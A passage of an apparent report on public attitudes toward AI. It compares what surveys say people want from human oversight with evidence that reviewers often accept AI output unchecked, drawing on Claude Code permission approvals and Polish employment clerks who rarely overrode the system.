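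In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 76 percent of respondents also said employers should disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed.

### What people say and what they do

Many people use AI without fully trusting it. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 51 percent had used AI to research a topic, but only 21 percent thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI. These answers may be consistent, because a person can use an unreliable tool sensibly by checking what it produces.

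Two-thirds of employees who used AI at work told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes people who said they did so rarely, but it leaves out any who would not admit it. The résumé-screening experiment found the same gap by observing people's choices. The AI's recommendations swayed even participants who thought them poor.

Usage records also give a reason not to assume that developers who want to sign off on AI's work will check it carefully. Claude Code users approved more than nine in ten permission prompts, and many experienced users stopped being asked at all. These users were not the Microsoft developers who were surveyed, so the comparison cannot show that anyone acted against their own stated wishes.

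People also overestimate how well they understand AI. Rutgers asked respondents whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics, but they got an average of 49 percent right, hardly better than the 48 percent for all respondents. Respondents are still the authority on what they would accept, but their opinions about whether a human reviewer would catch an AI's mistakes are much weaker evidence.

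An agency that let AI alone decide parole would therefore face broad public opposition, even if its system were accurate. Surveys are the right way to measure that opposition, but they cannot show whether adding an official would improve the decisions. The Polish employment offices gave clerks the final say, as most respondents would want, but the clerks almost never overrode the system. A more informative survey would describe the reviewer's job, including the time spent on each file and how often reviewers change the result, then ask whether that is the human involvement people had in mind.
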